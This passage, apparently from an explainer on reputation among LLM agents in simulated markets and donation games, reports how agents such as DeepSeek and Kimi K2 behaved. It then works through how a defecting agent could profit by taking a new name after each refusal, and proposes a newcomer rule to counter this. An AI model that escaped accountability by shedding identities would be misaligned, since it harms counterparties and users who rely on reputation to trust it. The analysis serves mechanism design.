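With DeepSeek, sellers behaved well and buyers rewarded them for it. With Kimi K2, nearly all products were high quality, but buyers usually avoided the customised version, and sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round. Buyers this cautious could eventually make good conduct unprofitable. The market differs too much from the donation game for a comparison to show the effect of temptation.

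Agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments also kept the same names throughout. All the studies described here are simulations, and an agent trading for a real user might be able to escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. This would undermine reputation even if every report were true.

Suppose agents take turns as donor and recipient, with the same payoffs as in Zhu and colleagues' donation game. A cooperator loses 1 by helping and gains 5 when helped, for a total of 4. If the others help anyone without a bad record, a defector who takes a new name after every refusal loses nothing and still gains 5. Defecting this way earns more than cooperating at any level of temptation, however accurate the gossip is.

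One solution is to help newcomers only after they have helped someone else. The defector would then gain nothing under each new name, while cooperators would still gain 4. In theory, this works at any level of temptation if agents are patient enough, because the benefit b that a newcomer misses is always larger than the c saved by defecting.

The rule also penalizes honest newcomers for other agents' misconduct, as in Tirole's model. It could not start cooperation in a group of only newcomers, because nobody would qualify for help yet.
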